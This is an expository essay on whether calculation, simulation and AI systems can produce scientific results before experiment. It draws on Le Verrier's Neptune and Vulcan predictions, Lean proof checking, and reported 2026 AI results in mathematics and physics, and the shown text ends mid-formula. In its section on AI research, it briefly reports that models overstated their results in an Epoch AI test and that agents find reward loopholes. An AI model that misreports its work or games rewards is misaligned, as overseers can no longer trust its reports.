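# Whether computation can yield scientific results before experiment confirms them

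## What counts as a scientific result, and what an experiment adds

Scientists often calculate a result well before anyone can test it by experiment or observation. Astronomers did this by hand in the nineteenth century. Computer simulation began in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) traces its spread to fields as varied as astrophysics, economics and medicine. AI systems now prove theorems, predict protein structures and propose new materials, much faster than laboratories can follow. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) reports that GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, had proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures, and that outside researchers had made 736 of them.

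A computed result is a claim from a calculation, simulation, proof or trained model that nobody has yet tested with a new measurement. Experimental validation tests the claim against such a measurement or, for things nobody can bring into a laboratory, against an observation. The value of a computed result before validation depends on what kind of result it is.

### Five kinds of computed result

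| Kind | Example | What could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | There is no largest prime number | A faulty step in the proof |
| A consequence of an accepted theory | Newton's law of gravity implies that, to a first approximation, the planets' orbits do not steadily grow or shrink | A slip in the derivation, or a failure of the theory |
| A numerical value for a particular system | The moment at which Mercury would cross the edge of the Sun on 8 May 1845 | Any of the above, a wrong input, or an influence that the calculation leaves out |
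| A learned prediction | The shape of an unmeasured protein, from a network trained on measured ones | A measurement of that protein |
| A proposed new law | Saturn pulls on Uranus and on the Sun as if it had two different masses | A conflict with any observation, old or new |

A theorem is the only kind of result that measurement cannot test. A theoretical physicist writing for Science 2.0 in November 2026 distinguished physics from mathematics on this basis, because a theory can be mathematically flawless and still describe a universe other than ours. The only risk with a theorem is an error in its proof, and a program called a proof assistant can check every step.

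A consequence of an accepted theory is about as reliable as the theory. A number computed for a particular system is less certain, because someone has to supply masses and starting positions and decide which effects are small enough to ignore. Such numbers can still be very accurate. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier predicted the 1845 transit of Mercury. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) reports that his time for the first internal contact was off by 18 seconds, while the standard Berlin tables were off by 77.

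A learned prediction has no derivation to check. The model has found a pattern in past cases, which may not be the law behind them. Channing and Ghosh reproduce a case in which a network forecast the paths of planets with high accuracy, though the forces it had learned did not match Newton's. I would expect it to predict poorly for a planetary system unlike those in its training data, and nobody could tell that from its accuracy on familiar orbits.

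A proposed law is the most vulnerable of the five to new evidence, though existing data can be enough to reject it. In 1823 the astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel tried the law in the table to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted path. According to Krajnović's *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021), Bessel needed Saturn to have 1/2482.2 of the Sun's mass when it pulled on the Sun and 1/2427.7 when it pulled on Uranus. The second figure clashed with what astronomers already knew of Saturn's effect on Jupiter, so he dropped the idea without any new observations. Confirming a law is harder. Several candidate theories of quantum gravity fit the existing data, and nobody has an experiment that can decide between them.

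### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a simulation by comparing the computed numbers with the true solution of the model's equations, and validate it by comparing those numbers with measurements. NAFEMS's short guide *What is Verification and Validation?* treats verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics.

The mechanics of verification show how little it has to do with the world. A computer usually cannot solve a continuous equation exactly, so the program cuts space and time into small cells, and the error shrinks as the cells do. Theory gives the rate. For a "second-order" method, halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter. The tester runs the program on a coarse grid and a fine one, with cells that differ in size by a factor r, and works out

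observed order = ln(coarse-grid error ÷ fine-grid error) ÷ ln(r).

If the answer does not approach two, there is probably a mistake in the code. (The cells must already be small for the test to work.)

The test needs an exact solution to measure the error against, and complicated equations often don't have one. In *Verification*, Roy describes how to invent one. The tester picks any smooth function, puts it into the equation, and adds whatever is left over to the equation as an extra term, so that the function solves the altered equation exactly. Roy does this for heat flow, using a made-up pattern of temperatures that no object need ever have had. On grids from 9 by 9 points up to 129 by 129, the observed order settles at two, so the code passes.

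Further calculation could correct a scientific result even before computers existed. Around 1840 Le Verrier worked out how the orbits of Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus slowly change. He added a further round of corrections, found them small, and concluded that only better values for the planets' masses could improve the result. But he had left out a different set of terms. Laskar recounts that when G. W. Hill included them half a century later, the calculated frequency of one of these slow changes rose from about 22.4 arcseconds a year to 27.7 (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The modern value is 28.2, so the earlier figure was about a fifth too low, and more algebra was enough to remove most of the error.

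In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed and different models can give the same output. Agreement with data therefore supports a model but doesn't prove it. Their logic is right, but it matters less for engineers, who define validation as checking whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use. The philosopher Eric Winsberg raises an objection that is harder to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on simulation, he points out that modellers sometimes choose equations partly because these cancel the errors of the numerical method. In that case, nobody can check the mathematics first and the physics afterwards, so it is sensible to judge the model and program together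 by their track record.

### Tests before and after the fact

That record can come from prospective or retrospective tests. In a prospective test, someone fixes the prediction before anyone knows the outcome. In a retrospective test, the outcome is already known and may have been available to the model or its makers.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from explaining it afterward. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill thought such predictions were useful for impressing the ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates Whewell's view with a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that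 the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down predictions for all hundred tosses before the first one and gets the first 99 right. This person also predicted heads for the last toss, and the results so far are the same in both cases. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more, because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method and reciting known results provides no such evidence.

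Mill's side is also partly right. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, sees what share is black, and proposes that the urn has about the same share. The hypothesis was built from the data, but the data still support it very well because we have good reason to trust the model of random draws. Similarly, Mercury's odd motion was known for decades before Einstein explained it with general relativity, his theory of gravity. The agreement still counted for a lot because he hadn't used the motion to build the theory.

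I think the date matters mainly because it helps show whether the known result could have shaped the prediction. Historians can investigate this for Einstein, but it is very hard to determine for a model trained on much of the scientific literature. Before giving such a model credit for matching known data, the physicist in Science 2.0 would want to know three things: whether the observation was in the training data, whether the developers used it to tune the model, and how many candidates they tried before publishing the one that fitted. A prediction with numbers and error bars, published before the data exist, avoids most of these problems, so for trained models a prospective test is worth far more than a retrospective one.

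### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier made two predictions of this kind, thirteen years apart, with the same law and much the same reasoning.

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found that earlier observers had recorded it as a star as early as 1690, and in 1821 Alexis Bouvard showed that an orbit could fit the old positions or the new ones but not both. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) lists the possible explanations: gravity might work differently so far from the Sun, the observations might be wrong, or an unknown planet might be pulling on Uranus.

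Le Verrier took up the problem in 1845. He first recomputed the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus and went through the old observations again, along with 262 newer ones. The discrepancy shrank but stayed well above the observers' errors. He called changing the law of gravity a last resort. He also ruled out a resisting medium, a large moon and a comet, which left an undiscovered planet as the remaining explanation.

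He then had to work backwards from the disturbance to the body that caused it, which mathematicians now call an inverse problem. He started by assuming a planet in the plane of the Earth's orbit, twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. The distance came from Bode's law, a rule of thumb for planetary spacing with no theory behind it. He then solved for the planet's mass, orbit and current position, over some 1,300 handwritten pages. On 31 August 1846 he published a predicted longitude of 326°32′, which is the planet's direction as seen from the Sun.

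Le Verrier wrote to Johann Gottfried Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 18 September. The letter arrived on the 23rd, and that night Galle and Heinrich Louis d'Arrest found a faint star that was not on a new chart of the region. By the next night it had moved. Its longitude was 327°24′, so Le Verrier's prediction was off by 52 arcminutes, a little under one degree. In England, John Couch Adams had reached a similar position but had not published it. James Challis at Cambridge had searched for the planet that summer and, as Krajnović notes, twice failed to recognise it.

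The rest of the prediction was poor:

| | Le Verrier, August 1846 | Later determination |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the Sun | 326°32′ | 327°24′ |
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth's = 1) | 36.15 | about 30.2 |
| Time to circle the Sun | 217 years | about 165 years |
| Mass (Sun's = 1) | 1/9,300 | about 1/19,400 |

Le Verrier had given limits for the planet's distance, 35.04 to 37.90 astronomical units, and the true value lay far outside them. By 1848 his colleague Jacques Babinet was telling the Paris Academy that nobody still believed the computed planet and the observed one to be the same. I think Le Verrier's defence was sound. A planet that is too far away and too heavy pulls on Uranus about as hard as a nearer, lighter one, so errors in distance and mass offset each other, but nothing offsets an error in direction. The data therefore determined the planet's direction well but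 its distance and mass poorly, and his stated limits did not reflect that. Observers corrected the distance by tracking the planet's orbit, and the mass by using its moon Triton, which William Lassell found within weeks of the planet's discovery.

In 1859 Le Verrier returned to Mercury's orbit and found that theory did not match 21 timed transits of the planet across the Sun, from 1697 to 1848. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun drifts slowly round, and the known planets accounted for about 527 arcseconds of drift per century. When he added 38 more, the theory matched every transit to within a second. Making Venus a tenth heavier would have produced the extra drift, but it would have undermined the explanation of how the Earth's axis tilts. So he proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit or, since nobody had noticed one, a swarm of smaller bodies.

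In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a dark body cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him, inspected the instruments, and came away satisfied. The supposed planet was named Vulcan, and astronomers looked for it during solar eclipses until 1908, but it does not exist. In 1915 general relativity retrospectively accounted for the extra drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, with no new planet and nothing adjusted to fit. The theory had a prospective success in 1919, when Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and colleagues observed an eclipse to test whether starlight passing the Sun bends by twice the Newtonian estimate, as Einstein's theory required.

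A referee comparing Le Verrier's memoirs on Neptune and Vulcan in 1860 would have found that each used the best theory of the day and closely fit data that were already known. The Mercury discrepancy was real, and Le Verrier had its size nearly right. His rule of changing the law of gravity last was reasonable both times, and if anything his success with Neptune in 1846 made Vulcan more believable. The referee could not have determined from the memoirs alone whether a planet was missing or the law was wrong, so astronomers had to look for the planet.

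Observation was also much less decisive for Vulcan than for Neptune. Two nights were enough to establish Neptune, because Le Verrier had said where to look and the planet was there. When a search for Vulcan found nothing, astronomers could still propose that it was a swarm too faint to see, and a single observer's honest mistake could sustain belief in it.

### The order of questions

Anyone judging how far a field can go by computing alone can ask six questions. Their order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

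1. Can anyone check the result without an experiment? For a theorem the answer is yes, and the inquiry can stop there.
2. Do scientists know the equations, and do they hold in this case? Newton's were good enough for Uranus and not quite good enough for Mercury.
3. Is there enough data? A learned predictor has little else to go on, and even with a sound theory the data may fix one quantity and leave another loose, as they did with Neptune's direction and distance.
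4. How have past predictions fared, counting the failures and giving most weight to prospective tests? In 1859 Le Verrier's reputation for finding planets rested on one case.
5. May one skip the test? That depends on the cost of a mistake as well as its likelihood: a planet that isn't there wastes some nights at the telescope, and a drug that doesn't work can harm patients.
6. How much of the field's time goes to testing? Where the answer is most of it, faster computing will not speed the field up by much unless it also cuts the number of tests.

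## Check whether a field can verify its results without experiment

Mathematics and theoretical computer science can go furthest by computation alone, because checking a result in these fields is itself a computation. A theorem only has to follow from its axioms and definitions. In theoretical computer science, a claim that a problem takes at least a certain number of steps is a theorem about an idealised machine, so testing it doesn't require building a chip.

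Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give an economic reason to expect such fields to advance faster. As new hypotheses become almost free, they argue, the cost of testing them limits how fast a field can progress. A proposed proof needs only computer time to check, without the laboratory work and subsequent patient trials that a proposed drug requires.

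### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A human referee reads a proof in ordinary language and fills in the steps that the author skipped. This can take months, and referees still miss mistakes. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. This is a complete example:

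```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a whole number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The second line states that 3 is odd, gives k = 1 as the proof, and tells Lean to check the sum by direct calculation. Lean works out 2 × 1 + 1, gets 3, and accepts the proof. With k = 2, Lean would have got 5 and rejected it.

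Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so calculation alone can't prove them. For example, to prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2k and 2m, where k and m are any whole numbers. The distributive law gives 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. Lean only has to confirm that the law applies. Longer proofs use earlier theorems in the same way, many of them from a shared library called Mathlib.

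Lean checks the statement in the file, which may not be the one the author meant. Someone who left out the "+ 1" in the definition above could get Lean to accept a proof that 4 is odd. An author can also slip in an extra assumption. A person therefore has to read the definitions, the final statement and the list of assumptions, but can leave the proof to Lean.

For some problems, a purpose-built program can check a solution without a formal proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems of this kind. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is very hard, but a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly.

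### Training and searching with a checker

Easy checking also helps developers build better provers. They can have a model attempt many statements, train it on the proofs that pass, and repeat. Game-playing programs improved in much the same way, because a computer can always determine who won. Mathematics had too few formal statements for training, so *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced 1.64 million statements. A slightly wrong translation does less harm here than in a published theorem, because the model can still learn from proving the altered statement.

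The other benefit comes when a model is looking for a proof. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a probability p of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a thousand, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of a correct proof. Without a checker, someone would have to find it among 2,999 or so wrong ones. (Real attempts are not independent, and if the model lacks a necessary idea, p may be close to zero however often it tries.)

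Lean can also reject a single bad step, so the search doesn't waste time building on it. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a language model proposes the strategy and Lean verifies each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

### The results of 2026

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs. The best known arrangement, a rescaled grid, gave n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured the same of every arrangement. The model proved that for infinitely many values of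 n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős built his grid from numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and it used established number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Nobody could have found the result by plotting points, because a fixed 0.014 exceeds C/log log n only when n is enormous. If C were 0.1, n would need about 550 digits. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. As the blog Computational Complexity (2026) points out, the original paper has no human co-authors, though people ran the model and verified its work.

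The Navier–Stokes result took far more computing. The Navier–Stokes equations describe a moving fluid as a continuous substance, and mathematicians wanted to know whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. This question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, the mathematician Alain Connes called these problems "totally inaccessible to computers" in 2000.

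OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) explains how a system of agents (copies of a model that can use tools and message each other) proved that the breakdown can happen. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, so it didn't have to guess which was true. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them this solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the start. GPT‑6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and check it.

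In this proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official rules allow that, but Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות* reports that mathematicians criticised the use of a specially designed force. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University presented a proof that uses no such force. Both theorems are about the equations rather than real fluids. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations no longer describe the fluid when the computed speed grows without limit.

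On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once, on 372 open problems. There were 722 at first. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* recounts that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release:

| | Share of the 372 problems |
|---|---|
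| Fully solved | 63% |
| Solved in special cases | 27% |
| Main result has a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Result is a counterexample | 21% |

The model tried about 4,000 problems, made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them, and fully solved about 6%. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt.

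The most surprising paper concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 says that these zeros all have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of such a result as science fiction. The proven bound limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16 that is about 100 trillion, which is too large to be much help because there are only about 280 trillion primes below x. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce the error to about 100 million.

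Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They had worked for about six weeks, and checking took a day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled, that the formal statement matched Riemann's, and that the proof used no extra assumptions. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. The same files prove a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions.

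Many mathematicians had published theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those theorems now hold without that condition. But in computer science, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from 26 October, announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Researchers had used that hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm, and those arguments have now lost their premise. Most experts had also believed Erdős's conjecture. Their confidence was a reasonable guide to what to work on, but it could not replace a proof.

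On 24 November OpenAI released nine more papers. One of them, according to the Random Archivist's *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, answers Smale's ninth problem, which concerns linear programming. A linear program asks for the best choice under a set of linear constraints, such as the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of each nutrient. Mathematicians already had efficient methods, but the proven limits on their running time grew with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the limit on its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Another paper disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which states that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid.

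These theorems are about how many steps an algorithm takes, but only a timed run can show whether it is fast on a real machine. One of the October results is a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects no practical use for it soon.

The best measure of how quickly open mathematical problems are being resolved comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks them by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI does not seem to be mainly good at finding counterexamples. However, ranking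 by mentions favours conjectures that have already been stated precisely, which suit a checker best.

### Cost, questions and understanding

The price of a computed result varies enormously. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars". The proof used about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. If the model spent as much on each of the 4,000 problems, including those it failed to solve, the price per result was nearer $1,000 to $11,000, far less than a mathematician's annual salary. A funder should therefore expect routine open problems to be cheap and the hardest ones to take computing power away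 from other work, as happened when OpenAI took agents off other Millennium problems to finish Navier–Stokes.

The value of choosing the question is harder to estimate. People had posed all the famous problems above, often decades earlier. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are limited, and that mathematicians come up with new ones while struggling with the old ones. It is unclear whether AI can take over that work. Mint uses the example of imaginary numbers to show that inventing a new kind of number takes a different skill from solving a stated problem.

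Understanding has fallen furthest behind. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that mathematicians knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was. Alpöge didn't release Claude's explanation in ordinary language, which he said was more than 250,000 pages long. Others soon cut the Lean code to 300,000 lines, and even to 76,000, according to Defector. Leading mathematicians have begun to follow the argument, though shorter code isn't always clearer.

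Some results are easier for mathematicians to understand than others. In *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an account of the debate in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney compares two of Alpöge's results. In July, after a weekend's work with AI, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Mathematicians understood it quickly and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later, Alpöge presented a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, with no clue to how anyone had achieved it.

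### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 8,000 researchers have since endorsed it. The medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution was only ever a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Working on a hard problem produces new tools, some of which matter more than the answer. Terence Tao, who published the declaration on his blog, compared the companies to a guest who dumps raw carcasses on the table and announces that the food problem is solved. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI kraakt 372 wiskundeproblemen* quotes the medallists' warning that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could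 destroy fertile ground instead of bringing new ideas to life.

OpenAI has partly conceded the point. It has consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI, based at the Institute for Advanced Study, about how to release its results. By late October it was calling its manuscripts "raw research data" and asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Aaronson is less patient with the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise to do research without AI and which complained that mathematicians had not asked for the October results. He imagines G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of strange new identities. But Aaronson wants human understanding to remain central, because he expects the new ideas to become useful once people have absorbed them.

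The unit distance proof is the best evidence against the medallists' fear. In the companion paper, Thomas Bloom asked whether it had taught mathematicians anything about discrete geometry. He answered "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that deep number theory matters to such questions far more than anyone had suspected. The Hadamard result supports the medallists. Their larger prediction, that new ideas will run out, will take years to test.

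None of this casts doubt on the theorems. A forecaster who wants to know how many open problems will be solved can ignore the objection. A funder who wants mathematics that engineers and physicists can use should expect to pay for explanation as well as proof. Theoretical physicists can also use a computer to check a long calculation, but not to check whether nature follows the theory behind it.

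### Research on AI itself

Machine-learning research depends on experiments, but they run on computers. Nobody can yet prove that a new training method will work well on a large model, so researchers have to train a model with it and measure the result. This test needs no laboratory because the trained network is itself the object being studied, whereas a simulated protein may differ from the real one. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so researchers try most ideas on small models first, although a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

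Scores can also be misleading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are good at finding loopholes that earn the reward without meeting the real goal. Agents have very little room to do this when Lean checks their proofs, but they can have a lot when they are scored on a benchmark for AI models.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do the inventive part of this work by asking them to devise a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT‑5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still fell short, and they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of inventive ability. This is only one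 task, and stronger models have come out since, but the results suggest that easy testing does not guarantee good ideas.

Progress inside the companies looks much faster. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

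Both findings can be true, because a model that writes code and runs experiments lets human researchers try more of their own ideas, even if it produces few good ones itself. METR's measure also covers only well-specified tasks, where success is easiest to check and training probably works best, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot work out for themselves how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than other causes, such as more chips.

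## Separate new calculations from new theories in physics

Theoretical physicists calculate what accepted theories imply, and they also propose new theories. Other physicists can check a calculation on paper, but only measurements can show whether nature follows a new theory. AI models are now excellent at the calculations. They have also begun to help physicists write new theories, but no experiment has confirmed any of these theories yet.

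### A gluon amplitude that isn't zero

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict what happens when gluons collide, physicists calculate an amplitude for each possible outcome. An amplitude is a complex number, and the square of its size gives the probability. Physicists usually draw each way the particles could interact as a Feynman diagram, then add up the contributions from all the diagrams. Diagrams without closed loops, called tree diagrams, give the first approximation.

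The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, n, but the total can be surprisingly simple. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a one-term formula for the case where two gluons have negative helicity and the rest have positive. (Helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion.)

Physicists often presumed that the tree amplitude was zero when only one gluon had negative helicity. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarization vector, which must be multiplied by another polarization vector or by a momentum. Physicists can choose the polarization vectors so that the product of any two is zero. All n must then be paired with momenta, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2, so every term vanishes.

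*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) identifies an exception. That choice of vectors involves dividing by a number that becomes zero when the gluons are "half-collinear". The momentum of a massless particle splits into two factors, and in this arrangement the first factors all line up while the second ones don't. This can happen if the momenta are complex numbers, or in a mathematical space with two dimensions of time, but not in ordinary spacetime, where the two factors are tied together. No collider could therefore measure these amplitudes directly. They are useful for understanding the theory, because a simplified version of it has a rich set of classical solutions that the previously known tree amplitudes seemed too few to reproduce.

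The physicists had worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons, by which point the expression had 32 terms. OpenAI's GPT‑5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case where one negative gluon decays into positive ones, and guessed a formula for any n. Leaving out a standard prefactor, it is

A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Each s and t is +1 or −1, depending on the directions of the momenta. Each factor is therefore +1, 0 or −1, and so is the whole amplitude.

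A stronger internal OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours on the problem. According to Metaverse Post's *OpenAI*, the model reached the same formula independently and proved it. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that the physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing the paper. They mainly checked it with the Berends–Giele recursion, an established method that builds each amplitude from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up the Feynman diagrams.

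They also checked the formula against Weinberg's soft theorem, which specifies how an amplitude must change as one gluon's energy falls to zero. It is easy to see that the formula passes, because as the last gluon's energy approaches zero, the last factor becomes exactly the one the theorem requires, and the other factors are the formula for n − 1 gluons.

The claim was only about what the accepted theory implies, so it needed no experiment, and other theorists could build on it right away. In March, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) announced a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. In August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derived the usual zero by a different method and noted the half-collinear exceptions. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, one of the gluon paper's authors,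 said the team might have found the trick the next day or might never have found it.

### Fifty unpublished problems

Physicists had picked the gluon problem for the model, so it is weak evidence of how often AI gets such calculations right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 research problems from experts in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Each problem had an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and, as far as anyone knew, unpublished. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. Many of the problems were variations on recent papers, such as redoing a five-dimensional calculation in four dimensions.

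The agents got no hints and had one attempt at the set under each condition. To make grading automatic, the team turned algebraic answers into numbers by specifying values for the variables.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without it | Average cost per problem with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
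| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at standard prices |

Astra's score at first appeared to be closer to 90%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the team gave Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its response identified mistakes in the experts' solutions instead, and the experts checked and agreed. The one question Astra did get wrong was an inverse problem, like Le Verrier's search for Neptune, in which it had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The question also involved some wordplay, so it is weak evidence that Astra struggles with inverse problems in general.

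Losing web access made little difference, which suggests the models have memorised much of the literature. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked. But leakage can't easily explain why Astra was right where the answer key was wrong.

In these problems, an expert had already chosen the theory and the question. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to new theory by changing a theory's assumptions and asking models what would follow. Without outside help, five models solved between 19% and 74% of the problems with changed assumptions, compared with 49% to 68% of those that required deriving published results. Strong models can therefore work out the consequences of an unfamiliar theory, at least when someone supplies it, though they still made conceptual errors.

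Physicists are already publishing more because calculations take less work. From January to October 2026 they posted about 30% more preprints in high-energy theory than in the same months of 2025, according to Understanding AI. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8%. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who runs up to 20 AI sessions at once, thinks many of the new papers are badly written but probably sound, though nobody has time to read them all.

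Some results will be wrong in ways that referees miss. In December 2025 the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London criticised a *Physics Letters B* paper based on work by GPT‑5. The paper was about whether certain changes to quantum theory are compatible with relativity. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he pointed out that Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had shown in 1990 that changes of this kind allow signals faster than light. The much stronger models released since then can also find such errors. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas, who wrote one of the faulty answers in TheoPhysEval, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it has a comment on nearly all of them.

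### Two laws that fit the same data

A new theory can pass every check on paper and still be wrong. Often several theories fit all the existing measurements, which philosophers call underdetermination.

For example, take Newton's law of gravity and a rival law that multiplies Newton's force by

1 + (1 + r/λ)e^(−r/λ)

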